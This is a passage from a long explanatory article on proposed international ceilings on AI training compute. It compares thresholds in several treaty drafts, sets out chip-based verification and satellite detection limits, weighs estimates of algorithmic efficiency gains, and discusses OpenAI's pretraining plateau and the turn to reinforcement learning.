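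*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that Kaplan went further. He thinks a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, even with no restriction on the pace of its internal research. This prediction comes from Anthropic, which believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, and they may need larger runs to keep up. If so, a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP would first hold back the less efficient developers, while Anthropic could carry on as before.

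### Why the Machine Intelligence Research Institute chose 10^24

A limit of 10^24 FLOP is nearly a thousand times lower than the compute used in a frontier run of almost 10^27. Scher and colleagues defend a limit this low mainly by arguing that nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They think a ceiling that is too high could end in human extinction, while one that is too low would deprive the world of some useful AI until negotiators raised it. A reader who accepts that comparison will want a wide margin, but one who puts the risk of extinction near zero will see mostly the loss of useful AI.

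They also based the ceiling on capable models rather than the largest ones. It is about a thousandth of the compute estimated for GPT-6 Astra, but a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. They wanted it somewhat below the level of near-frontier models in 2025 to leave a buffer for better training methods, which will make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time any agreement takes effect. Anthropic's disclosure a year later strengthens this part of their case, because it shows that a developer can compete using far less compute than the largest runs.

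The drawback is that the ban covers a lot of ordinary AI development. Qwen3-8B is small enough to run on a good home computer, yet Alibaba could not legally train a successor at the same scale. A company with 1,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month. At the institute's 2025 price of roughly $500,000 for 16 H100s, that cluster would cost about $31 million, which many firms and universities with no plans to build superintelligence could afford. The draft would let officials approve larger runs for exempted purposes such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

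#### Models that already exist

By mid-2025, according to Scher and colleagues, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. That may be an undercount, since Epoch AI had identified 33 models above 10^25 FLOP. Developers had released the parameters of many of these models for anyone to download.

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is a precedent for setting a limit below what countries already have. It required the United States and other naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Navies can scrap warships in public, but no government can recall a model file that thousands of people have copied. The institute's draft therefore lets people keep using existing models and restricts only further training. Miotti's ban on possession would have required states to remove existing models above the limit, which the institute considers infeasible.

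The limit on further training, 10^23 FLOP, is about half a percent of what OpenAI is thought to have used for GPT-4. This is a little looser than Nardo's rule, which would have banned any fine-tuning of GPT-4. Under the 10^23 limit, OpenAI could still correct faults in GPT-4 or adapt it to a new task, but not do the kind of heavy reinforcement learning that has produced much of the recent progress.

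#### Runs that need approval

A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to hand over its training code, give officials access to its data, and estimate the total compute in advance. It could use only methods on an approved list, and on-site American and Chinese inspectors would both have to approve the run in writing. The institute calls 10^22 FLOP the Monitored Threshold, but it works as a licensing threshold.

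Scher and colleagues wanted this level to be high enough that hobbyists would not cross it by accident. They calculate that 16 H100s would take about a week to reach it. Few individuals own that many. Multiplying 16 chips by 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP/s and the 604,800 seconds in a week gives 9.6 × 10^21 FLOP, so the estimate assumes that the chips run at their full 16-bit speed. At 38% of that speed, the rate Meta achieved, reaching the level would take 19 days, though 8-bit arithmetic would make up some of the difference.

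The drafters describe all their numbers as best guesses that negotiators would need to revise.

### How inspectors would check compliance

Every proposal with a serious verification plan starts from the chips, because a training run gives off no smoke or radiation that inspectors could detect. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into finding existing chips, tracking new ones from the factory, and making sure that known chips aren't used for anything forbidden.

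The institute's draft gives governments 120 days to find every cluster larger than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, and move it into a declared facility. Each government would send an international technical body a register with the location, type and number of its chips, and update it at least every 90 days. Anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give two weeks' notice and wait for approval. Broken chips would stay on the register until inspectors certified their destruction.

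Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the facilities. Governments could also demand inspections of suspicious sites, use satellites and other intelligence, interview researchers and protect whistleblowers. Most of these measures have precedents in other technologies. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities, and American and Soviet (later Russian) inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of the START I arms treaty. In the United States, the government might have to compensate owners for chips it took over.

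Al Ramiah and colleagues would build more of the checking into the hardware. One of their mechanisms, offline licensing, gives a chip a fixed budget of operations, and the chip stops or slows down when it has used them up. The owner must then apply for a new licence, and an authority could impose a pause by refusing to issue any. They think a firmware version could be ready after less than a year of research, but that a well-funded opponent might be able to tamper with it.

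A sturdier design would put each chip in a sealed enclosure with a small supervising processor. The processor would attach a signed receipt to each intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it. Adding up the receipts, back to the random starting parameters, would give the total compute behind a finished model, which is the training footprint Nardo wanted to limit. This hardware doesn't exist yet, and Al Ramiah and colleagues expect it to take several years to develop.

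Miotti's treaty gives much less detail on verification. States would report their own large concentrations of chips and accept some form of independent investigation, then negotiate over an international agency afterwards. A government deciding whether to ratify would not know how anyone would check its rivals' compliance.

### A lower ceiling is harder to check

The lower the ceiling, the smaller the clusters inspectors have to worry about. The table shows how long two clusters of H100s, running at 38% of full speed, would take to reach different ceilings. The smaller cluster is the largest that the institute would leave unmonitored, and the larger is about the smallest that satellites can reliably pick out.

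| Ceiling (FLOP) | 16 H100s | 10,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 5 years | 3 days |
| 10^25 | 53 years | 1 month |
| 10^26 | 530 years | 10 months |
| 10^27 | 5,300 years | 8 years |

A site too small for a satellite to recognise would need most of a decade to exceed a ceiling of 10^27 FLOP, so inspectors could concentrate on very large sites. A site that size could exceed a ceiling of 10^24 in about three days, which is why the institute needs a register that covers clusters as small as 16 chips. A 16-chip cluster would take five years to reach the lower ceiling, and the drafters hope that by then its owner would be too far behind to catch up.

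Koopmanschap and Barten doubt that anyone could find every cluster smaller than 10,000 H100s. They take that threshold from a test of an automated system for recognising data centres in satellite images. The system found every facility in the sample that could draw more than 10 megawatts, roughly what 10,000 H100s need, and missed all four of the smaller ones. Smaller facilities look more like ordinary commercial buildings, employ fewer people and leave fewer records. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't think inspectors could fully rule out a site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s if its owner were actively hiding it.

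Ownership records can help detect violations, but they are incomplete. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that something like a million might remain unaccounted for. Those chips would not necessarily be in secret data centres, but a government could not rule out a violation from the records alone, and a tiny fraction of a million chips would be enough to exceed a ceiling of 10^24.

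They are more optimistic about new chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms supply the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. With so few factories, governments could track chips as they leave, or in the worst case stop production. Monitoring chips in known facilities also doesn't get much harder as the ceiling falls, since inspectors could order a site to switch off if they couldn't tell what it was doing. Finding hidden chips is therefore mostly a problem at the start of an agreement, and it grows with each year of unregistered production.

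The numbers make these conclusions look more precise than they are. The 10,000-chip figure comes from a single piece of open research, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. But Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, and leave out legal obstacles and how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. Any of these could become a problem before satellite detection does.

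A low ceiling does make one part of the inspectors' job easier. Scher and colleagues argue that governments should stop training before anyone has made a model that is dangerous to use. Once such a model exists, inspectors would have to control what people do with it as well as what they train, which would require much more intrusive monitoring of every data centre running AI. With a ceiling of 10^27, inspectors would have fewer sites to find, but they might have to monitor everything that happens inside them.

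Even good verification doesn't help much if important countries stay out. The institute estimates that if the United States halted alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if only the United States and China halted, someone else might catch up in a couple of years. It acknowledges that neither government currently wants such an agreement, and proposes to begin with transparency and confidence-building measures. These would at least give negotiators a better idea of how many chips they could account for before they had to agree on a ceiling.

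## How cheaper training methods shorten the delay

Nardo's ceiling would not let a developer use as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-4 until March 2029. A developer could legally train a model with GPT-4's abilities much earlier, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute.

### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Researchers call improvement in training methods algorithmic progress. When a new method halves the compute needed for a given ability, a developer can train an equally able model with half the compute or a better model with the same compute as before. To compare models trained with different methods, researchers multiply training compute by the gain in efficiency since some reference date and call the result effective compute. If methods are three times as efficient as they were in 2022, a run of 10^24 FLOP should produce about as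 good a model as 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have produced then.

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho prefers the term "software progress" to the slightly misleading "algorithmic progress", because better training data may account for most of the gain. Ho gives the example of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

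A ceiling on raw compute leaves developers free to use more efficient training methods. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) estimates that each year the compute a dollar buys grows 1.5-fold, spending on chips 2.5-fold and algorithmic efficiency threefold. Together, these increase effective compute about 11-fold a year, which the paper rounds down to 10. Under Nardo's ceiling, raw compute could grow only 1.58-fold a year, but effective compute would still grow 4.7-fold (1.58 × 3), nearly as fast as raw training compute grows today without a limit.

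### How fast methods improve

Epoch AI published the best-known estimate in 2024, based on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Epoch found the pretraining compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). That is a fall by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to 3 (0.48 orders of magnitude).

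That figure is still widely used. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 times a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's 2025 guess of about 4. Studies since 2025 have mostly widened the range.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined the results of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability score, C, and related it to training compute, F:

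C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much the score rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The estimate of k, 0.168, comes from Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained several sizes with the same recipe. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. This factor depends heavily on which Llama models are used to estimate k. It is 4 a year with the Llama 2 family and 20 with the Llama 3.1 family.

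Aaron Scher, first author of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, got even higher estimates by measuring how quickly developers catch up. *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* (Scher, 2025) tracks the least compute anyone had used to reach each of several ability levels between 2023 and 2025. The median fall across levels was 16-fold a year, and a weighted average was about 60-fold. Taking other evidence into account, Scher settled on 20-fold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

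At the low end, Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, found that training became only 1.57 times as efficient each year. They trained small models, using up to 10^19 FLOP, with the published methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times as efficient.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* and found that improvements shared across the industry raised efficiency 7.5-fold between early 2023 and late 2024, or a little over threefold a year.

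#### Why the estimates disagree

Some of these studies measure different things. Scher measured catching up to existing models, whereas Ho and colleagues tried to isolate progress at the frontier. Catching up is easier than building the first model of its kind, because the developer knows the goal is reachable and can often train on the existing model's outputs. Epoch's 2024 estimate covers only pretraining, while Ho's own best guess in 2026, a factor of 10 a year with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, also includes post-training.

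The data are also poor. Scher's estimates of yearly efficiency gains range from 2 to 30,000 times across individual ability levels, partly because one inefficient model can distort a trend. For example, Grok-3 was the first model to reach one of the levels, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it about a week later with far less compute. The apparent tenfold gain came from Grok-3's inefficiency rather than from a week's progress in training methods. Ho concedes that the 2024 study wrongly assumed all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one.

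The gain from a new method may depend on the size of the training run. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) retrained small models with older components to try to reproduce Epoch's finding that methods had become 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The improvements they tested together gave a factor of only 7.9. Including other researchers' estimates for improvements they hadn't tested still left the total below 100.

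Most of the missing gain seems to come from the Transformer, the design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and modern language models use. Its efficiency advantage over the older LSTM design grows with training compute, from 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP to 26 times at 3 × 10^16 FLOP. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, Gundlach and colleagues estimated a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times, or about 2.1 times a year. They attribute 88% of it, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch to the Transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data.

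That explanation extrapolates a long way, from experiments of at most 10^18 FLOP to training runs roughly ten thousand to a hundred thousand times larger. But it would explain why Patel and Han found so little progress with small models.

| Estimate | What it covers | Fall in compute needed per year | OOMs per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.7× to 3× | 0.43 to 0.48 |
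| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models | 6× | 0.78 |
| Scher | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× to 60× | 1.2 to 1.8 |
| Mertens and colleagues | Shared progress, 2023–2024 | about 3× | about 0.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Selected training methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | 0.32 |
| Patel and Han | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 0.20 |
| Ho's 2026 guess | All training, including post-training | 10× | 1.0 |

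For a developer trying to match GPT-4, the rate of catching up matters most, so threefold a year is a fairly cautious assumption.

### When GPT-4's ability becomes legal

GPT-4 used 1.45 OOMs more compute than Nardo's anchor of January 2022. The ceiling closes that gap by 0.2 OOMs a year, and algorithmic progress closes it from the other side:

years to wait = 1.45 / (0.2 + yearly efficiency gain in OOMs)

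If training methods become three times as efficient each year, the wait is 1.45 / 0.68 = 2.1 years. A model with GPT-4's effective compute then becomes legal in February 2024, five years before a training run of GPT-4's size does.

That calculation assumes OpenAI trained GPT-4 with the methods of January 2022. If OpenAI used the best methods available when it released the model in March 2023, only later improvements count. The gap had shrunk to 1.2 OOMs by then, and closing it takes another 1.8 years, until December 2024. The true date probably falls between the two estimates.

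| Efficiency gain per year | Legal from, counting gains since January 2022 | Legal from, counting gains since March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| None | March 2029 | March 2029 |
| 1.57× | August 2025 | April 2026 |
| 3× | February 2024 | December 2024 |
| 6× | June 2023 | June 2024 |
| 10× | March 2023 | March 2024 |

Even at the slowest rate of improvement in training efficiency, it becomes legal to train a model as capable as GPT-4 about three years early. If efficiency improves tenfold each year, the delay after GPT-4's actual release is at most a year.

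These dates assume that researchers under a ceiling would improve their methods as quickly as they have without one.

### DeepSeek-V3 as a test

DeepSeek, for example, trained DeepSeek-V3 with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and released it in December 2024, when Nardo's ceiling would have been 3.9 × 10^24. Under the stricter yearly limits in Nardo's table, the 2024 maximum was 2.5 × 10^24, so DeepSeek would have had to wait until 1 January 2025.

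DeepSeek then built its reasoning model, R1, on top of V3. Scher and colleagues estimate R1's training compute at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, almost exactly the limit for January 2025.

A developer could therefore have kept roughly to the target and still had, less than two years after GPT-4, a model that the institute counted as near the frontier in late 2025. V3 used about a ninth of the compute that Nardo attributed to GPT-4. A ninefold reduction over the 21 months between the two releases is 3.5-fold a year. The real improvement was probably larger, because V3 was the better model.

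More efficient training methods also shorten the delay under a fixed ceiling. V3 used three times the 10^24 FLOP that the institute's agreement would allow. If methods improve threefold a year, a developer could have matched V3 within that limit by the end of 2025. In Scher's comparison of two Alibaba models, Qwen3-30B-A3B surpassed Qwen2.5-72B seven and a half months later with about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a tenth as much. Some of that saving came from letting the newer model reason at length before answering, which moves part of the computation from training to use.

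#### Would V3 have existed without larger models?

DeepSeek trained V3 when there was no ceiling on training compute and other companies had already trained much larger models. Developers can use a larger model to write or select training text for a smaller one, or train the smaller one directly to imitate it. Direct imitation, called distillation, can save a lot of compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the ability of BERT, a Google language model, with 3% of the compute.

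These savings look like algorithmic progress in the statistics because researchers usually count only the compute used on the smaller model. Ho suspects that distillation also helped DeepSeek come close to OpenAI's o1 within months. If V3 depended on larger models in the same way, the figure of 3 × 10^24 FLOP understates the compute needed to make it.

Distillation can't easily explain the whole trend. Ho and colleagues still found a sixfold gain after leaving out models they identified as distilled, and including those models gave similar results. The test is imperfect because developers often don't say whether they used distillation.

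Nardo's ceiling would have done little to stop developers from training models on GPT-4's answers, because OpenAI had already trained GPT-4 by March 2023 and could presumably have kept offering it. Nardo's rules count GPT-4's footprint toward a model built on its parameters, but not toward one trained only on its text. Nardo described the list of rules as unfinished, so a treaty could close this gap, but inspectors would then have to trace where training text came from.

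### Going beyond GPT-4

A ceiling should delay models better than GPT-4 for longer than models that match it. Distillation can bring a small model close to its teacher, but as Ho points out, it doesn't let a developer surpass the best current models with the same compute. Once developers had matched the largest existing models, they would have no better model to distill.

It is unclear how much a compute ceiling would slow progress at the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that compute explained 80–90% of performance at the frontier. If so, a ceiling would remove most of the progress. Ho and colleagues' figures suggest a weaker effect. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 points a year in their data, and they calculate that it would have risen by about 0.3 with training compute held fixed. By that estimate, a freeze on training compute would cut the pace of progress by a little less than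 half.

Mertens and colleagues probably overestimate the importance of compute. They compare Llama 2 70B, the best model in the first period of their data, with GPT-4.5, the best in the last. GPT-4 came out during the first period and was far stronger than Llama 2, so it must be missing from their sample. The top model's compute grew nearly 5,000-fold in about two years in their data, whereas Epoch's trend of fivefold growth a year gives a factor of 25. GPT-4.5 was also inefficient by OpenAI's own standards.

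Ho and colleagues assume that a new method helps small and large runs equally. Their range for progress at fixed compute is 0.1 to 0.5 points a year, so the data are compatible with anything from a severe slowdown to a barely noticeable one.

The findings of Mertens and colleagues agree with the other evidence on how much compute it takes to match an old level of ability. Among the large developers, the least compute needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, fell 50-fold over the period.

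### A ceiling that moves downward

Nardo anticipated the problem by making the effective training footprint a measure of effective compute. If a major innovation divides the compute needed for a particular score by some factor, the footprint of every model trained with it is multiplied by that factor. For example, a run of 10^24 FLOP with methods three times as efficient would count as 3 × 10^24 FLOP.

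With this correction, March 2029 becomes the date for GPT-4's ability as well as its size, but only if the correction is accurate. But if the footprint may grow by 0.2 OOMs a year and methods improve by 0.48, the permitted raw compute must shrink by 0.28 OOMs, or 47%, every year. Starting from 10^24 FLOP in January 2022, the limit would fall to about 4 × 10^22 by December 2026, a seventh of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in 2020. A developer could still train a much better model than GPT-3 within that limit, but could not repeat GPT-3's original training run.

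Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had called for a falling ceiling the day before Nardo's post appeared. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, an article for *Time* magazine, Yudkowsky (2023) wanted governments to shut down the large computing clusters, set a ceiling on the compute anyone may use to train an AI system, and "move it downward over the coming years" as training became more efficient. Both plans need a falling limit on raw compute, but Yudkowsky's would have to fall faster because he wanted to stop progress towards dangerous systems altogether, while Nardo wanted to let it continue slowly. To hold effective compute constant while methods improve threefold a year, governments would have to cut the limit by two thirds annually.

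In the institute's draft agreement, Scher and colleagues let governments change the thresholds during negotiations or after the agreement takes effect, instead of tying them to a formula. Officials can then respond to new evidence, but each reduction becomes a new political dispute.

### Who would measure the gains

Somebody would have to decide how much more efficient training had become, and the published estimates differ enough to change the policy completely. At Patel and Han's rate, a factor of 1.57 per year, efficiency gains almost exactly cancel the permitted growth, and the raw limit would still be about 10^24 FLOP today. At Ho's best guess, a factor of 10 per year, the limit would have fallen to about 10^20 FLOP, far below what OpenAI used for GPT-2.

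Measured efficiency gains also depend on the test. Mertens and colleagues found that shared progress had raised efficiency 7.5-fold on MMLU-Pro but 11-fold on a set of hard mathematics problems. A company lobbying for a looser limit would prefer MMLU-Pro because it shows the smaller gain. Developers might also train specifically for whichever test the law used, and officials could then mistake the higher scores for evidence of better training methods.

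Multiplying the footprint by a separate factor for each innovation would probably overstate their combined effect. Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time, and the individual gains multiplied to 21.7. When they applied the improvements together, the gain was only 7.9. A regulator who multiplied the separately approved factors would have set the limit nearly three times too low.

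If efficiency gains depend on scale, there may be no single factor by which officials could adjust a compute limit. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) notes that multiplying compute by efficiency works only if progress helps training runs of every size equally. Gundlach and colleagues show how much the measured gain can otherwise depend on the model chosen for comparison. In their example, a series of increasingly large mixture-of-experts Transformers gains about 63% in efficiency every year compared with the older LSTM. Compared with an ordinary Transformer, the same models are always about twice as efficient, so the annual gain is zero. Officials would have to keep tightening the limit if they used the first comparison, but would have to cut it only once if they used the second.

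Regulators would also have to decide whose methods to measure. Among smaller models, Mertens and colleagues found that some developers used compute up to 61 times more efficiently than others, and that one company could train two models whose efficiency differed more than 40-fold. If regulators used one factor for the whole industry, the most efficient companies could train models well beyond the intended level of ability. A separate factor for each company would be fairer, but inspectors would need access to each company's most valuable trade secrets, and companies would have a strong reason to hide improvements.

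A government could avoid most of this by setting a fixed annual cut to the compute limit in law, such as halving it each year. Developers would know the limits years in advance, and nobody could lobby over the measurements. But if training efficiency turned out to improve tenfold a year, models' effective compute would still grow fivefold a year, and officials would again have to argue about how fast methods were improving.

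### Whether a ceiling slows the search for better methods

Researchers need compute to test new ideas, so a ceiling might also slow algorithmic progress. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) is the first systematic attempt to find out how much. Peter Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, listed 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in V3. For each one, Barnett went back to the original paper, added up the compute for its experiments and estimated the speed of the hardware.

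The Transformer took only 4 × 10^19 FLOP to develop, including all the comparison runs, on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of operations, but some of these still needed a lot of hardware. For example, ZeRO, a technique for spreading a model across many chips, required a cluster about as fast as 50 H100s, although the researchers didn't have to train a whole model to show that it worked.

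Barnett then asked how many of the innovations would have been possible under various caps. Even a drastic limit, either the compute used for GPT-2 or eight H100s, would have allowed about half. By the outside estimates, GPT-2 used at most 5 × 10^21 FLOP, a two-hundredth of the ceiling in the strictest treaty proposals. Barnett's cap is also stricter because it covers all the experiments behind an innovation together. An ordinary training ceiling applies to each model separately, so researchers could run as many small experiments as they could afford.

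The study may underestimate the compute needed to discover new methods. It leaves out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and everything that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic have kept secret. The compute used for innovations with significant requirements also grew 2.5-fold a year. If that continued until 2028, the median innovation of this kind would take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100s. However, researchers with less compute would probably waste less of it and look for methods that take little compute to test.

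The larger weakness is that Barnett counts innovations without weighing them. Half the innovations could bring nearly all of the gain or very little of it. Gundlach and colleagues found that most individual changes improved efficiency less than twofold, while the Transformer accounted for most of the progress they could explain. The Transformer could have been developed well under Barnett's GPT-2 cap, but researchers limited to runs of that size would have got much less benefit from it and might not have realised how good it was.

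For this reason Gundlach and colleagues think that restricting compute could substantially slow algorithmic progress. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) makes a similar argument. It separates advances that work at any scale from those that help only with a lot of compute, and concludes that researchers could keep improving models if the world's compute suddenly stopped growing, but that the largest gains seem to need scale. According to Ho, Alex Paino, who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Under a compute ceiling, developers could not run the large-scale tests that show which ideas fail.

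The evidence on this side is weaker than the evidence on Barnett's, because it depends on extrapolating from tiny models. It also concerns model design more than data. Ho observes that capabilities recently kept improving for a year without much growth in training compute, and credits better data for much of the improvement. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering helps small models most, because they have less capacity to waste on bad text. If so, a compute ceiling would keep developers at the scale where better data helps most. However, most of the collections in Patel and Han's study are selected from the same stock of web pages, and filtering those pages again can bring only limited gains.

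A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP or more would probably slow the search for better methods but not come close to stopping it. Developers would keep the existing scale-dependent gains at that size but lose the further gains from larger runs. The rate of threefold a year was measured while compute was growing fast, so it may be too high for a long moratorium. But the 2029 date for GPT-4's ability would hold only if the ceiling cut progress almost to nothing.

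### Restricting research as well

Barnett concluded that compute caps would have to be combined with other measures, such as legal restrictions. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) goes further and argues that governments wanting to restrain AI for more than a few months would probably need some limits on research.

Lowering the ceiling deals with training in monitored data centres, but algorithmic progress also makes small, unmonitored clusters more dangerous. A cluster of 16 H100s, the largest that the institute would leave unmonitored, needs about five years to perform 10^24 FLOP. If methods improve threefold a year, then after three years the same cluster could get the same result in about ten weeks. If they improve tenfold a year, it would take two days. Inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller clusters, and Barnett thinks compute controls would become unworkable if someone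 could eventually train a dangerous model on a single consumer graphics card.

A country can also recover from some enforcement failures, such as a broken monitoring system, more easily than from the spread of knowledge, because it cannot make thousands of researchers forget a published technique. Barnett classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse.

For these reasons, Scher and colleagues would ban research that advances general AI capabilities towards superintelligence or makes the compute limits harder to verify. Inspectors would check compliance partly through interviews and whistleblowers. Relatively few people can advance frontier AI, so a government that recruited many of them for a secret programme might attract attention.

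Verification would still be much harder than for chips. Researchers could move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and a government with classified laboratories might be doing no forbidden work and still be unable to prove it. If AI systems can do the research themselves, tracking human researchers will achieve little.

Officials would find it hard to decide which work to restrict, too. If, as Patel and Han found, most of the recent improvement in pretraining came from data, a ban on new algorithms would not cover the main source of improvement. Officials would also have to restrict some work on collecting and filtering text, and much of that work looks the same whether a company is building a search engine or a more capable AI model.

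## What training compute misses, and limits based on measured capability

A developer that has reached a compute ceiling can still improve its model after pretraining, through reinforcement learning and by letting the model work longer on each answer. OpenAI relied heavily on both between 2023 and 2025, and its models improved quickly with little increase in pretraining. In late 2026 the chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic debated whether developers should limit something closer to capability than compute is.

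### Two years with little growth in pretraining

For several generations, each new GPT model took about 100 times as much compute as the one before. Transformer calculated that GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP if OpenAI had kept to that pattern. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used only 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the model, which it released in August 2025. That is about three times Epoch's figure for GPT-4, and less than OpenAI had used for GPT-4.5 six months earlier.

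Tripling in 2.4 years is growth of about 0.2 OOMs a year, the rate Nardo had proposed as a worldwide limit. Epoch marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative, and it could be off by a factor of 30, so the match is partly luck. But if the figure is roughly right, OpenAI's training compute grew no faster from GPT-4 to GPT-5 than Nardo's limit would have risen, though from a much higher starting point.

OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved either. A pretrained model gives every possible next token a probability, and its loss is low if it gave high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next. OpenAI reports the loss as log-perplexity:

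log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability given to the correct token)

A score of 0.91 means the model typically gave the correct token a probability of about 40%, or e^(−0.91), assuming the score uses natural logarithms, as is usual. OpenAI runs the test on a fixed snapshot of its own code that it keeps out of training, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

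GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91 in 2023. GPT-4o, o1 and o3, which OpenAI released over the next two years, all had losses between 0.90 and 0.91, and GPT-4.5 did somewhat better at 0.876. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, read further values off OpenAI's chart and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss began to fall quickly only with GPT-5.3, in early 2026.

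Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before. The index uses the method of Ho and colleagues to combine many benchmarks into one number for each model. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, tracks the length of the tasks that models can complete, and growth in that length sped up by 40% in October 2024. Epoch notes that both changes came at roughly the time developers turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer.

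The return of pretraining in 2026 didn't produce an obvious jump in Epoch AI's index. The record score rose from 147.5 in June 2025 to 155.1 that December, set by GPT-5.2 Pro, and then to 162.5 in June 2026. It gained 7.6 points in the last six months of the plateau and 7.4 in the six months after it. Each score is uncertain by about three points, so a modest speed-up could have gone undetected. Other companies' pretraining may also have followed a different course.

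### An unplanned test of a pretraining ceiling

OpenAI's pretraining compute plateaued much as it would have under a ceiling set in 2023, and capability grew faster than before. However, the plateau has several flaws as a test of a ceiling.

OpenAI was short of chips. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that the company had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025, and by one estimate 44% of its compute went to inference. Reasoning training offered gains comparable to those of a larger pretraining run at a tiny fraction of the cost. A company that has to stop scaling without such an alternative will do worse than one that stops because it has one.

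Developers also kept training large models. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* relays a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic finished training Claude 3.5 Opus but chose not to release it. Anthropic used the model to write training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet and to judge its answers during reinforcement learning. Anthropic may have chosen this approach because it gave customers most of the benefit at a much lower price. It charged $15 per million output tokens for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with $75 for its previous Opus model. A compute ceiling too low to train Claude 3.5 Opus would have deprived Anthropic of this source of training data and feedback. Anyone who looks only at released models will therefore underestimate how much pretraining contributed.

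The plateau in OpenAI's loss could also be partly an artefact. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the chart doesn't correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually produces fewer, longer tokens, each harder to predict, so the change could have hidden an improvement in the model. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Mowshowitz doubts it but accepts that it is possible, partly because OpenAI's sample of held-out text is small.

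Benchmark scores may overstate what reinforcement learning achieved, because it works best where a computer can check the answer, and many benchmarks consist of such questions. Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that it had "finally worked" in language models, but that it had been conclusively demonstrated only in competitive programming and mathematics (Patel, in *How Does Claude 4 Think?*).

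The gains may also have come from easy improvements that developers could make only once. In 2025, Epoch researchers expected that post-training compute could keep growing at its 2025 rate for little more than a year. Developers returned to pretraining in 2026, which fits that prediction, but they also had many more chips by then.

xAI provides a useful comparison, because it kept scaling during these years. It used several times as much compute for Grok 4 as OpenAI apparently did for GPT-5, and testers did not find Grok 4 markedly better. Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University said that xAI had "kind of tried to brute force their way to a result". So during this period extra pretraining compute was a poor substitute for good methods.

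This evidence suggests that a limit on pretraining compute alone would have done little to slow progress for about two years. It is much weaker evidence against a limit on all training compute, which would also have covered OpenAI's reinforcement learning.

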